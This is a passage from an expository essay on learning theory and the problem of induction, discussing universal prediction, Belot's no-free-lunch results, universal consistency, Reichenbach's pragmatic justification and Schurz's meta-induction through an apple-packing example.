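This does not contradict Devroye's theorem, because Lattimore and Hutter's method requires Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. Hilary Putnam used a similar construction in 1963 to show that for every learning machine, there is a regularity that it cannot learn but another machine can.

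The most serious objection is that the length of a description depends on the choice of language, as it did in structural risk minimisation. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the problem with functions on the numbers 0 to 18, where arithmetic starts again at 0 after 18. The functions x and x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) both fit the data f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, but the first predicts f(0) = 0 and the second predicts f(0) = 9. The first seems simpler, but each belongs to a family of 361 functions, and a language could give the second a one-letter name.

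Lattimore and Hutter reply that changing the language changes every complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This helps in the limit. With a fixed amount of data, a guarantee that holds up to a constant is of little use unless one can argue that the language is a natural one, because any labelling of the ten billion kinds has a very short description in some universal language.

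Ebtekar and colleagues replace absolute simplicity with simplicity relative to a learner's vantage point, which is all the information the learner already has, such as its data, software and programming languages. Programs can consult this information, so using a language the learner already knows adds only the few bits needed to point to it. The choice of the first language therefore matters much less.

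Their main theorem measures predictions by log loss, which is log₂(1/p) bits when a forecaster gave the actual outcome probability p. If a rival's total loss on some data is 50 bits lower than the universal method's, the rival's program must contain about 50 bits of information about those data that the vantage point lacks, up to a constant that does not depend on the rival or the data. A second theorem shows that no short program can reliably produce such information from what the learner already has.

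The guarantee is relative to rival methods and does not ensure accurate predictions, as the method's proponents acknowledge. It also depends on the vantage point, just as the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation depends on the hypothesis class. The universal approach has therefore moved closer to the model-relative one. It requires much less specific knowledge, but it is not computable. Ebtekar and colleagues regard their method as an ideal for comparison, and they cite preliminary evidence that modern neural networks are similarly biased towards short programs.

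### Failure without weights and without a deadline

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot 2020) strengthens the sceptic's case because its results require no weighting of cases and apply even to learners with unlimited time.

Belot's learner receives an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and predicts each digit before it appears. It succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. Every predictor, computable or not, succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. If a predictor makes its last mistake at digit 100, its predictions match every later digit, so the first 100 digits determine the rest. There are only countably many finite beginnings, so each predictor succeeds on only countably many sequences.

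No predictor is best, either. For every predictor, another succeeds on all the same sequences and some others. Every predictor also has an "evil twin", which always predicts the opposite and fails on every sequence where the original succeeds.

A more lenient standard allows infinitely many mistakes, as long as their share of all predictions tends to zero. Each predictor then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but these are still rare in the sense that they form what topologists call a "meagre" set. A set is meagre if, when two players build a sequence by taking turns to add digits, the second player can always keep the sequence out of the set. Here the second player can do so by adding, on every turn, enough digits that contradict the predictor to make at least half of all predictions so far wrong. Belot proves that, for any forecaster that announces probabilities, the sources of data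 whose true probabilities it learns also form a meagre set.

The packer cannot always safely ignore a meagre set, because every probability distribution over sequences gives some meagre set probability one. If each apple is rotten with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the share of rotten apples tends to 0.9 with probability one, yet the set of sequences with this property is meagre. Calling success rare in Belot's sense therefore also involves choosing a notion of size.

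These results do not contradict Stone's theorem, by which a single rule approaches the Bayes error under every distribution, because Stone assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution. Belot's sources can change their behaviour at any time and in response to everything that has happened so far. A forecaster that reports the share of ones so far learns every source that produces independent digits with a fixed probability of a one. By Belot's theorem, such sources are therefore meagre among all possible sources. So even universal consistency relies on a strong assumption that the future will be like the past.

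### What convergence in the limit is worth

If the packer accepts that assumption, Stone's theorem guarantees that the error will approach the Bayes error as the sample grows. But Devroye's theorems show that no fixed sample size guarantees the error will be close to the Bayes error for every orchard. Philosophers of induction have long debated whether eventual convergence is a reason to use a method when there is no bound on how long it will take.

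Hans Reichenbach argued in *Experience and Prediction* (1938) that it is reasonable to use induction even without knowing whether it will succeed. Suppose an apple packer wants to estimate the long-run share of rotten apples. Reichenbach's rule is to use the share observed so far. If that share settles down to a limit, the estimate will eventually come as close to the limit as the packer likes. If there is no limit, no method can find one. The packer therefore has nothing to lose by using the rule.

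The standard objection, which Reichenbach recognised and Wesley Salmon later pressed, is that infinitely many other rules have the same property. For example, one can add to the observed share any correction that eventually shrinks to zero. The same is true of classification. A rule is still universally consistent if it calls every apple rotten until it has a million examples and then switches to k nearest neighbours. Devroye's slow-rate theorem strengthens the objection, because it shows that one cannot repair the criterion by also requiring a fixed rate of convergence for all distributions.

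One answer is that convergence is a minimum requirement, which more than one rule can meet. It excludes rules that keep failing where others would eventually succeed, such as the decision tree that splits stripes forever and never learns the checkerboard.

Kevin Kelly and other formal learning theorists add a second requirement, that a method should revise its conclusion as few times as possible before reaching the truth. Suppose apples arriving in order are either all sound, or sound up to some number and rotten from then on. A packer who assumes that all are sound until a rotten one appears revises that conclusion at most once. A packer who starts by predicting that the rot will begin at apple 1,000 may have to revise twice, first when apple 1,000 is sound and again when rot appears later. The requirement therefore gives a reason, from the first apple, to expect more of the same.

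However, the argument depends on which possibilities the packer takes seriously, and it does not extend to noisy labels. If the probability that a kind of apple is rotten could be either 0.9 or 0.1, every finite run of labels is possible in both cases. Further data can then always make a method that is sure to converge change its answer again, so no limit on the number of changes is certain to hold.

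Gerhard Schurz, in *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), replaces the promise about the limit with a comparison that holds at every stage. He recommends "meta-induction", which combines the predictions of all available methods according to their past success. Ebtekar and colleagues use a simple version that multiplies each method's weight, after every outcome, by the probability the method assigned to that outcome. With 1,000 methods that start with equal weights, the total log loss exceeds the best method's by at most log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, for every sequence of any length. Over 10,000 apples, the difference is at most 0.001 bits per apple.

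Schurz concludes that relying on past success is justified without assuming that nature is uniform, because meta-induction does nearly as well as the best available method whatever nature does. Wolpert objects that meta-induction predicts no better than a coin toss on average over all sequences. Both claims about performance are true, since on most sequences no available method does better than a coin toss and there is no success to follow. But Wolpert argues that Schurz's guarantee only compares methods on the same sequence, which standard Bayesian decision theory does not treat as a reason to prefer a method. Wolpert also doubts that meta-induction describes science, where researchers compare only a few theories at a time and do not revise them after every observation.

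In classification, a guarantee about the limit is more useful when the packer can also test. Suppose the packer wants a classifier with an error of at most 0.05. Each time the sample doubles, the packer retrains a universally consistent rule and tests the result on a new, larger batch of apples, stopping when the measured error plus a safety margin is at most 0.05. The packer can keep the probability of ever accepting a worse classifier below 1 per cent by dividing that allowance among all the tests. If the Bayes error is below 0.05, the search ends with probability one, because the rule's error approaches the Bayes error and the margin shrinks to zero.

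But the packer cannot know in advance how long the search will take. If the Bayes error is above 0.05, the search will probably never end, and the packer can never be sure that the Bayes error is the reason rather than slow learning. Also, no test on this year's crop can show that next year's will be like it.
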